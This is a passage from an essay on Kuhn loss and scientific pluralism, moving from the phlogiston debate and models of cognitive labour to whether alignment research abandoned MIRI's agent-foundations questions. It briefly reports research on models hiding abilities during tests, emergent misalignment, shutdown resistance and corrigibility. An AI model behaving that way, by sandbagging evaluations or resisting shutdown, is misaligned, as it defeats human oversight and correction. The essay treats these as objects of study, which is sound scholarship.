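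Kusch also disputes Chang's evidence that many chemists resisted Lavoisier's system. In France, 45 authors had accepted its main points by 1789 and another 24 did so in the 1790s, while only 6 continued to resist. Three people on Chang's list of doubters and opponents had died by 1786. Chang also counts Lavoisier's ally Berthollet as undecided, though Berthollet publicly attacked phlogiston, and Chang says little about why the converts changed their minds.

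The objection Kusch considers most important concerns trust. He grants for the sake of argument that experiments and theory alone did not settle the matter, but argues that chemists could still have had excellent reasons to side with Lavoisier, because they also had to judge whose reports were reliable. In 1790 and 1791 several German chemists claimed that freshly made mercury calx gave off no oxygen when heated, and that Lavoisier's sample had absorbed water from the air. When their opponents found oxygen, these chemists replied that the water had not been properly removed. To agree on the result, the two sides had to agree on who had done the experiment competently, which they could not do without already agreeing on the result. Sociologists call this the experimenters' regress.

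Sigismund Hermbstädt of Berlin broke the deadlock in 1793. He heated fresh calx, some of it supplied by his opponents, in front of more than a dozen witnesses, including his opponents' students. Each time, the oxygen weighed as much as the calx had lost, and resistance weakened within months.

This is good evidence that German chemists were right to believe Lavoisier, but it does not follow that all of them should have stopped working on phlogiston. Scientists can agree on which theory is probably true and still want a few people to pursue another. The episode even gives some support to interactive pluralism, since the defenders of phlogiston provoked their opponents into doing better experiments. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, takes a middle position, arguing that chemists could rationally have given up phlogiston or kept it. His reason is that several leading chemists identified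 phlogiston with hydrogen, a real substance.

### Kitcher's division of labour

Philip Kitcher's 1990 article *The Division of Cognitive Labor* made the case for dividing effort more precise. It showed that a community can be more likely to succeed if some members work on an approach that everyone considers inferior.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches to the same problem. With n people working on it, the better approach has a 0.9n/(n + 1) chance of success and the weaker one 0.5n/(n + 1). If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

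1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate chances. With eight people on the better approach and two on the weaker, p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.33. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.67, or 0.13, so the chance of at least one success is 0.87.

| People on better approach | People on weaker approach | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.818 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.858 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.867 |
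| 7 | 3 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.854 |

Dividing the group helps because each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before. The tenth person on the better approach raises its chance of success by less than 0.01, while the first person on the weaker one raises its chance from zero to 0.25.

If all ten chose the approach more likely to succeed, nobody would work on the other. Kitcher pointed out that a desire for credit can correct this. Suppose the people on a successful approach share the credit equally. With a split of seven and three, each member of the larger group can expect 0.9/8, or about 0.11, of the credit for a success, and each member of the smaller group can expect 0.125. Anyone who switched groups would expect only 0.10, so nobody has a reason to switch. This split also happens to be the best one for the community, ahead of eight and two by 0.0005.

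In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected that real scientists know neither the chances of success nor what everyone else is doing. When they relaxed the assumptions that scientists do know these things in simulations, the results changed and sometimes reversed. The example's result also depends on its numbers and on the two approaches succeeding or failing independently. If we replace the weaker approach's 0.5 with anything below about 0.09, all ten people should work on the better one. If the weaker approach can succeed only when the better one does, moving two people to it lowers the overall chance of success from 0.82 to 0.80.

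A more serious limitation for Kuhn losses is that both approaches in the model are ways of answering the same question. If researchers use the weaker approach to study a question that the better one doesn't address, moving everyone to the better approach leaves no chance of answering that question. The model then understates what the field would lose.

### Zollman's networks

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman studied how communication affects the survival of rival ideas. In the model, doctors choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses the treatment that seems better, sees the results of some colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability.

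Suppose the old treatment works half the time, and the new one works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The true figure is 60, and the doctors are 60 per cent confident of this. If one of them tries the new treatment on ten patients and it works for only four, confidence should fall to 40 per cent. A result this bad or worse happens by chance about one time in six. If every doctor hears of it and the other results are evenly balanced, they all return to the old treatment, collect no more evidence about the new one and never discover their mistake. In a community with fewer links, some doctors don't hear the bad news and keep using the new treatment, and their later results may persuade the rest. Zollman found that less connected communities were slower to agree but more often right.

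In a 2010 article, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman applied this idea to stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected bacteria, but in 1954 Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than a thousand patients and found none. Most researchers dropped the idea until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. This is a good example of a false dissolution, but it fits the model poorly. Misleading results in the model are due to chance, whereas Palmer found no bacteria because his staining method did not show them, so more results from the same method would not have helped.

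Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the model under a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helps only when there are few researchers, small samples and little difference between the options. The model is therefore a poor reason to restrict communication in general. But the danger it illustrates is real, because people who stop testing an idea also stop producing the evidence that could correct them. Funders can reduce that danger by paying someone to keep testing the idea, without restricting who hears the results.

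### The costs

Keeping rival approaches alive takes researchers away from the leading one, and most losing approaches probably deserve to lose. Kuhn went further, arguing that scientists do detailed and difficult research because they take the foundations of their field for granted, and that this research is also what eventually exposes a paradigm's faults. If they had to keep defending the foundations, they would have little time for anything else.

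Kitcher's example can illustrate part of Kuhn's point if we suppose that an approach achieves nothing with fewer than five people but otherwise follows the same formula. Assigning two people to the weaker approach then wastes their effort and lowers the chance of success from 0.82 to 0.80, though an even split still raises it to 0.85. If each approach needs at least six people, a group of ten cannot support both. Token support for a rival can therefore be worse than none, and a small field may be right to concentrate on one approach.

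Some dissent is harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) gives climate scepticism as a hard case and concludes that pluralists must specify which kinds of disagreement they want. A reasonable minimum requirement is that supporters of a losing approach can state the question it is trying to answer and what result would count against it.

### What funders and editors can do

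Funders who take pluralism seriously would reserve some money for minority approaches, give each enough to do real work, and allow more time for results. No scheme designed to do all this seems to have been evaluated, but there is evidence about longer and more tolerant funding. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary US government grants. The Institute's scientists produced roughly twice as many papers in the most cited 1 per cent, but also more papers that attracted little notice. They were also more likely to move into new topics, though this does not necessarily keep old questions alive. The Institute chooses its scientists carefully, so selection may explain part of the difference, although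 the researchers tried to correct for it.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found signs that dominant scientists can keep others out of their fields. They studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders might have brought their ideas sooner if they had expected a fairer hearing.

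Editors influence who gets that hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosopher Helen Longino's conditions for healthy criticism, which include places to publish dissent, public standards for judging it and a real response from those it criticises. An editor could send a paper from a minority approach to at least one reviewer who knows how to use that approach, and publish replies from the majority.

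Funders can also pay rivals to test their theories together. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported such a project on two theories of consciousness, whose supporters agreed in advance on what each theory predicted. The results, from 256 participants, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and contradicted some important predictions of both theories. Neither side gave up its theory, but each now has to explain why those predictions failed.

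## What alignment research asked before and after language models

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Early researchers mostly used mathematics and philosophy to ask how an ideal agent should reason. From about 2020, the field shifted towards experiments on trained language models, and this work has grown much faster than other approaches. To judge whether the field lost anything in this shift, we need to know what researchers used to ask, what they ask now, and who still works on the older questions.

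### What agent foundations set out to explain

Much of the older research came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000. By its own account, MIRI first tried to speed up AI because it assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. Ten years later it made agent foundations its focus, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what ideal or self-modifying agents would do.

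Soares and Fallenstein set out the research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They thought that no amount of testing could justify trusting a system more intelligent than people. As a small example of the danger, they described a program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features its designers considered relevant would not have revealed this.

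Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem first, and compared the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because he thought no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible moves. The tree is far too big for this, but practical chess programs can be understood as approximations to that search. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general. They admitted that practice has often come before theory, but thought this too risky where mistakes can kill people.

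They chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, and that mattered for alignment in particular. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely hand over to AI. For instance, programmers should not rely on a machine that has reasons to deceive them to work out how to prevent that deception.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, organised many of these problems around one idea. The best-known model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, and no computer could run it. A real agent is part of the world, smaller than the world and able to change itself.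 Five questions follow from this or from the 2014 agenda:

- How can an agent trust a successor that is more intelligent than it is? It cannot predict the successor in detail, and a theorem in logic by Martin Löb prevents a system that reasons by formal proof from trusting all proofs of its own kind.
- How should an agent handle uncertainty about mathematical facts? Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply, but a real one may have to bet on a calculation it has not finished.
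- How should an agent make decisions when it is part of the world it is reasoning about? If it can predict its own choice, it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it chose differently.
- How can people build an agent that lets them correct it? Researchers call this property corrigibility, and it is difficult because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody changes it or switches the agent off.
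- How do an agent's concepts match the world? If we define diamond by an arrangement of atoms, and the agent's model of the world does not contain atoms, something has to determine what counts as diamond.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the question about decisions with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. P would then be true, because in logic a statement of the form "if I take the $10, …" is automatically true when the agent does not take the $10. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, and it never learns from its mistake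 because it never tries the $10.

### What took over

Most alignment work on language models starts with training from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If a reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, it predicts that people will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, has a chapter on learning from feedback and another on assurance, which begins with safety evaluations.

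Evaluations test what a model can do and tends to do, including whether it has dangerous knowledge or hides its abilities when it detects a test. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as deception, so they can explain or monitor the model's behaviour.

Others produce bad behaviour to study it. Giving a model a little extra training on one harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports three training runs on insecure code, each measured at two points. The trained models gave misaligned answers between 1.75 and 5.25 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect was small, and in four of the six measurements the margin of error extended down to zero.

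AI systems now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours on a known fault in another model. Each agent reads earlier work, proposes a remedy and trains the model within a fixed budget. A separate evaluator then scores the result on data the agents have not seen. This method requires a fault that can be measured. Soares and Fallenstein had looked for nearly the opposite kind of problem, one that people would have to understand before they could delegate anything.

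### When the change happened

MIRI began to look beyond agent foundations before language models became important. Its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, all on agent foundations. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) added a second agenda of eight research areas for systems that learn. In 2017 MIRI made a new, engineering-heavy line of research its main focus.

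In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research it had begun in 2017, as distinct from its work on agent foundations, had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support its Agent Foundations team over the next two years but did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and it announced in its newsletter of 14 June 2024 that the team would leave at the end of the month (MIRI, 2024).

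MIRI (2024) put its yearly expenses for 2019–2023 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million and expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, so its budget did not collapse. These totals cover everything MIRI does, so they do not show how much it spent on agent foundations. MIRI attributed its lack of fundraising partly to "scaled-back alignment research ambitions".

Evidence from one organisation doesn't show what happened across the field, and the wider evidence is less clear. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, analysed the existing literature and found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. In a field growing like this, agent foundations could become a smaller share of the research even if nobody stopped working on it.

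How much language models displaced also depends on who counts as part of the field. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gender bias and data poisoning. By that definition, agent foundations was never more than a tiny part of the field, and language models had hardly anything to displace. The narrower community that read MIRI's work is better to study because it had treated the questions of agent foundations as central.

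### How the field divides its effort now

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes the field agenda by agenda for the year to 30 November 2025. It estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models to improve their outputs. Most of the industry pays for this. Adding up the review's lists gives these totals:

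| Area | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | no total given |
| Evaluations, including attacks on models | 183 | no total given |
| Iterative alignment, during and after initial training | 18 | over 500 |
| Agent foundations and closely related theory | 49 | 7 to 43, incomplete |

The last row combines six agendas: agent foundations, trust in successors, two on corrigibility, one on concepts, and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. The staff figure excludes agent foundations, for which the review gives no estimate.

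The gap is large, but the comparison exaggerates it. The 500 include AI company teams that carry out the later stages of training, who presumably spend much of their time making products more useful. The comparison also looks different when measured by publications, because theorists publish a lot for such a small group, while companies keep much of their work private. Some people and papers are also counted under several agendas.

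The figures are rough too. According to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, its compilers spent about two hours on each entry. A reader from one organisation complained that the titles listed under its name did not exist. The first edition appeared in 2023, after the field had already shifted towards language models, so the series cannot show how researchers divided their time before the shift.

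### Who still works on the older questions

Abram Demski, one of the MIRI researchers who lost their jobs, continues to study when one agent can trust another. Scott Garrabrant, who left at the same time, co-wrote a December 2024 paper on how descriptions of the world at different levels fit together. John Wentworth and David Lorell work on which concepts two minds should share. Elliott Thornley works on agents that do not resist being shut down. Kosoy's group has only about three people, but its funders include two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the research agency ARIA.

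In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) returned to the often-stated claim that AIXI fails as a model of an agent inside its world. They aimed to state these failures precisely and prove that they occur, using a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations.

Agent foundations also has new recruits. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* had an entry for Alex Altair's agent-foundations group, and the next edition lists Altair's report on a fellowship called Dovetail.

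Research on uncertainty about mathematical facts continues less directly in the work of a few theorists who want to predict a neural network's behavior by reasoning about its structure. They want these predictions to be at least as accurate as those made by running the network on many samples. This raises the old problem of how to form good expectations about a calculation without carrying it all out. The best-known earlier result on that problem is a method called logical induction.

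Some of the older questions also appear in experiments:

- Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied why some models resist shutdown, and whether the cause was self-preservation or unclear instructions.
- Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues wrote a set of test questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases, in which someone has already predicted what the agent will choose.
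- Several groups use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, which resembles the problem of trusting a more intelligent successor.

These experiments show how particular models behave. The 2014 agenda dealt with the same subject but a different question, namely what would justify trusting systems that nobody had built yet.

A count of research agendas can easily miss such experiments. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* matches current agendas to older problems. It lists 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 that could help with corrigibility. All six are either theoretical or about rethinking what AI should be aligned with. They don't include the tests of shutdown resistance, although those tests clearly bear on whether people can correct a model.

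### Why researchers left or stayed

The main reason MIRI's leaders gave was lack of time. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed quickly enough, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected. MIRI's June newsletter reported that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that agent foundations would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

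They had not concluded that experiments on language models were doing that work instead. Bourgon wrote that the field was mostly working on topics unrelated to the central difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away. Soares and Yudkowsky went further and thought people should find ways to become more intelligent before attempting alignment.

One reader of the newsletter reasonably asked why MIRI would stop funding agent foundations when it wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, since the point of a halt is to gain time for such work. Someone at MIRI, who was glad that the research existed, replied that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it themselves.

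Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the turn to policy, arguing in a note attached to Bourgon's statement that research was still MIRI's greater strength. Thiergart thought MIRI should hire more people to do experiments and draw on its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could use.

Researchers who adjust existing models justify their approach differently. As the *Shallow review* reconstructs their reasoning, they expect fairly smooth progress, think current language models are not very dangerous, and hope that similar models can develop into human-level AI. If they are right, methods that work now should keep working with modest changes, and there is less need for a theory of ideal agents.

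In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski explained why he was continuing his research. He thought confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, was the main thing holding back AI safety, and several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to carry on much as before. He also wanted to work more openly, because secrecy at MIRI had deprived him of feedback and probably slowed the research. He had been out of work for just over a month, had not secured a grant, and was asking readers for monthly donations.

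## Testing for Kuhn loss in alignment research

Agent foundations makes up a small share of alignment research, but that alone does not show that the field has lost a question or an answer. Some people would object that alignment research cannot have undergone Kuhn loss, because it never had a paradigm to replace.

### A field without a paradigm

Kuhn loss can occur in alignment research even though researchers often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that they have not agreed on the concepts, theories and methods to use. Even an immature framework can contain questions and answers that its successor lacks. The same reply applies to Verronen's parallel objection about phlogiston chemistry.

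Agent foundations had such a framework. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page about the Dovetail fellowship's work, accepts the label but adds that researchers in the field generally agree on a cluster of problems they want a paradigm for. A community can drop a problem it agreed on even if it never agreed on how to solve it.

The phlogiston debate suggests that losses are likely in an unsettled field. Vihalemm agreed with Verronen that losses occur when a subject moves from natural philosophy to its first real paradigm. If experiments on language models are becoming alignment's first paradigm, then on their view we should expect questions to disappear now.

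The objection does limit what could have been lost. A field without shared standards seldom has accepted answers, so most of its losses will be questions. Researchers in such a field also try many ideas and abandon most of them, so the first check matters more than usual.

### Evidence for and against a loss

It is best to decide what would count as evidence before looking for it. In this table, "before" means before the shift to language models in about 2020.

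| Check | Evidence for a loss | Evidence against | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the question legitimate? | Several people worked on it before, and agendas listed it as a main problem | Only one or two people pursued it | Research agendas, workshop programmes, forum archives |
| 2. Was there an accepted answer? | A result that other researchers used | Only proposals with known faults, in which case the most the field lost is a question | Papers and the later work that cites them |
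| 3. Did the field stop asking without good reason? | New agendas and courses omit it, and nobody has shown it to be mistaken | Someone answered it, is still working on it under another name, or found a false assumption in it | Syllabuses, calls for funding, journals, researchers' statements |
| 4. Does the field still recognise the problem? | Present or planned systems face it | It arises only for agents that nobody will build | Tests of current models, companies' plans |
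| 5. What did the loss cost? | Researchers repeat old mistakes or slowly rediscover old results | Nobody can name anything that would have gone better | Comparisons of new papers with old ones |

Syllabuses can help test for Kuhn loss because teachers have to choose which topics to include. *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course that Aaron Roth teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, covers calibration, debate between AI systems and when a machine should defer to a person. Its list of topics does not include uncertainty about mathematical facts or trust in successors. One course is weak evidence, but the same omissions in ten such courses would be hard to dismiss.

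Journals will soon provide better evidence. The new Alignment Journal has Vanessa Kosoy on its senior editorial board and Marcus Hutter and Paul Christiano among its advisers, so theorists can expect its editors to judge their work fairly. If it publishes almost nothing on the older questions over the next few years, editors' prejudice will not be a good explanation.

Researchers' statements about whether the field lost something important need more care, because people who lost their jobs in agent foundations have a reason to say it did, and people at AI companies have a reason to say it didn't. Researchers' explanations of why they stopped working on a question are more useful than their opinions about whether the loss was important.

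### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

The clearest case to test is uncertainty about mathematical facts, because it is the one older question with a celebrated answer. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should think there is about a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory allows only a probability of 0 or 1. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so its probability must be 1. By the same reasoning, the probability must be 0 if the digit is not a 7.

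The problem easily passes the first check. The statistician I. J. Good recognised it in 1950, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules of probability in 1967, and MIRI put it on its 2014 agenda.

### What logical induction proved

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. Each day a slow but reliable process proves more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices for all sentences. Traders then look for mistakes in the prices.

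Let T₁, …, T_n be a trader's purchases and sales up to day n, and let W be any assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with what the process has proved so far. The trader's holdings are then worth

W(T₁ + … + T_n).

A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such assignments, this value can grow without limit while the possible losses stay limited. A reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader can exploit it using a strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently).

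One of the many consequences of this condition is that a logical inductor's prices must settle down. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and make 20 cents each time, without ever risking more than 40 cents. The condition also prevents a sentence and its negation from both costing 40 cents forever, because a trader who didn't know what the sentence meant could still keep buying one share of each for 80 cents and collect $1 whichever was true.

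Similarly, if the reasoner keeps charging 5 cents for claims that some distant digit of π is a 7, a trader who buys them all will gain about 5 cents per share, because roughly a tenth of them pay out. The price must therefore approach 10 cents if no efficient method predicts the digits.

It is not obvious that a logical inductor can exist, since traders react to the prices and the prices must anticipate the traders. Garrabrant and colleagues solved this by requiring each trader's orders to change smoothly with the prices. Let V(φ) be the price of sentence φ and T(φ) the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, with sales counted as negative. Now adjust every price by the rule

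new price = V(φ) + T(φ), cut off at 0 and 1.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. A computer can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so its total gain never reaches $1.

To extend this from one trader to all of them, the algorithm gives each a budget and combines them into one giant trader, with less weight on traders later in the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, the giant one could too. The price rule prevents the giant trader from doing so, so no single trader can either.

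Smooth trading also avoids a paradox. The sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price if traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise. When their orders change smoothly with the price, a stable price always exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. Their algorithm has the first 12, including good calibration, long-run consistency and trust in its own future beliefs. They designed it only so that a computer could run it and no efficient trader could exploit it, then proved that the other ten properties follow from these two. No algorithm could have all 17, because three of them conflict.

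This is an achieved answer by the second check, because it had an exact criterion, a construction that meets it, and proofs that it does what people had asked for. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a paper from outside MIRI that builds on the method, calls it the "crown jewel" of research on the subject. But Garrabrant and colleagues called it a partial solution, and it has severe limits.

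### What the method cannot do

The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". It also cannot be limited to one question, so someone who wanted to know about a single digit of π would have to wait while it priced a vast number of irrelevant sentences.

Nobody can work out in general how long the wait would be either. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price must be above that threshold if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price is below any threshold after its deadline. One of the two searches must eventually succeed, because a logical inductor never becomes certain of a sentence that has no proof. But logicians have shown that no program can decide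 provability for every sentence, so no program can compute these deadlines.

Garrabrant and colleagues said that logical inductors were not meant for practical use, and compared them to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which shares its basic idea with many practical methods. They hoped their work would lead to useful methods in the same way. Logical induction therefore answers the question of what good reasoning about mathematics would look like in principle, but not the question of how a real machine should do it.

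### Does work on language models use it?

A few researchers do use logical induction. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, uses the theory's limited traders to measure and train language models. The traders compare a model's probabilities for a few related claims, such as a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two formats.

One of Dragonevskiy's theorems explains why more training data may not make a model consistent. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognisable style. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give the claim a 60 per cent probability when a question resembles the first author's style and 40 per cent when it resembles the second's. If the model traded at these probabilities, someone could sell it a $1 bet on the claim for 60 cents, buy the same bet back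 for 40, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. The model correctly treats style as evidence of who is writing, but a user's wording is not evidence about the claim.

In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, such traders could make a guaranteed profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked. Training a model against a trader cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative probabilities. This can happen because a model that gives 50 per cent to everything is consistent about negations. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed the problem. The largest model had a different problem. It became almost perfectly consistent while being nearly certain about most items, which shows that consistency is not enough for good judgement.

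In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues asked whether simple traders and ordinary training methods could produce something useful in a limited domain. Ten years later, Dragonevskiy's experiments come close to testing that question.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) also measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts, but they started from prediction markets and earlier consistency tests. For example, if a model gives both main American parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, a trader can profit by betting against both. More consistent models tended to be better forecasters, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. But when Paleka and colleagues used trading to correct a model's forecasts, the forecasts became more consistent only on the checks used in the correction,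 and they did not become more accurate.

Theorists at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, are trying to replace logical induction for some purposes. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, if each of two circuit outputs is 1 half the time, a first estimate is that both are 1 a quarter of the time. An argument that the outputs share an input would change that estimate. A logical inductor learns from experience which patterns hold, whereas this kind of estimate comes from the structure of the problem, so it may also capture why a statement is true.

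Nobody has a general method for this yet. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, but also reports obstacles to building an accurate estimator. The proposed requirement resembles a logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a narrower problem. It predicts the average output of a simple type of neural network from its structure, with much less computation than running the network on many random inputs. These networks are untrained and have random weights, so this is a long way from predicting what a language model will do. The British government's AI Security Institute helped to fund the work through its Alignment Project, which is evidence that a funder still considers the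 question worthwhile.

Most work on language models appears to ignore logical induction, but the problem it addressed remains. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that strong reasoning models mostly obey the basic rules of probability within a single conversation but often break them across conversations. When the models had to update their probabilities without first reasoning in writing, their success at two tasks was at least 30 per cent lower than with correct updating. Letting them reason narrowed the gap considerably. These tasks involve uncertainty about the world as well as about calculations, so they bear only partly on that problem.

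On the third check, the question has moved. A small group is pursuing it in neural networks, and others still use the 2016 answer. The problem easily passes the fourth check, because language models have to guess the results of calculations they have not finished. It is harder to judge how much progress was lost. More interest in logical induction might have produced consistency training several years sooner, but Paleka and colleagues' failed correction suggests that the idea of a trader was not what was missing. Overall, this does not look like a Kuhn loss.

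### Trust in successors

Trust in successors is a better candidate for a lost question. MIRI treated it as a main problem in 2014, but nobody had a full answer that could later be lost. Logical induction supplied part of an answer, because a logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs in most cases. Trusting a different and more capable system to act well requires much more.

The question now often comes up in a practical form, which is when to trust one AI system's work on another. Anyone following the strategy described in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) has to decide this, because the strategy is to control the motives and options of AI systems well enough to use their work to make the next generation safe. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University lists a forthcoming paper, "Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?", in the slides for *Conceptual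 Research on AI Safety*, and a paper under review at the Alignment Journal deals with delegating approval to AI reviewers that may themselves be misaligned.

A plan for supervising the next model does not have to answer MIRI's more general question about successors, but Abram Demski and a few others still work on it. Like the cause of gravity after Newton, the question seems to have been pushed to the margin rather than lost, though this could change quickly if only a handful of people are working on it.

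### Correctability

Researchers increasingly use experiments, such as tests of whether a model resists shutdown, to study how to build an agent that lets people correct it. These experiments answer only part of the old question, because they can't show what would make a more capable model keep accepting shutdown when resisting would help it reach its goal.

Theory has not disappeared either. Roth's course includes the off-switch game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. Suppose a machine thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to a person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for a person who will stop it when the action is harmful, the average is 5, because the −6 is replaced by 0. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears if the machine is certain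 what the person wants and weakens if the person makes mistakes, so the model is a partial answer.

The question of correctability has therefore moved, except for a theoretical part. We would have good reason to call that part lost if every shutdown experiment only described how current models behave and courses stopped teaching the theory.

### Were these questions artefacts?

Some researchers would say that nothing was lost because the questions were about imaginary machines. MIRI's difficulty with successors arose for an agent that accepts only formal proof, and Demski and Garrabrant's puzzle about the $5 and the $10 arose for an agent that searches for proofs about its own choices, but language models do neither. Critics add that work on ideal agents hasn't yet produced good predictions about real systems. Conitzer asks whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract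 superintelligence and today's models, and whether agency is a good way to think about AI at all.

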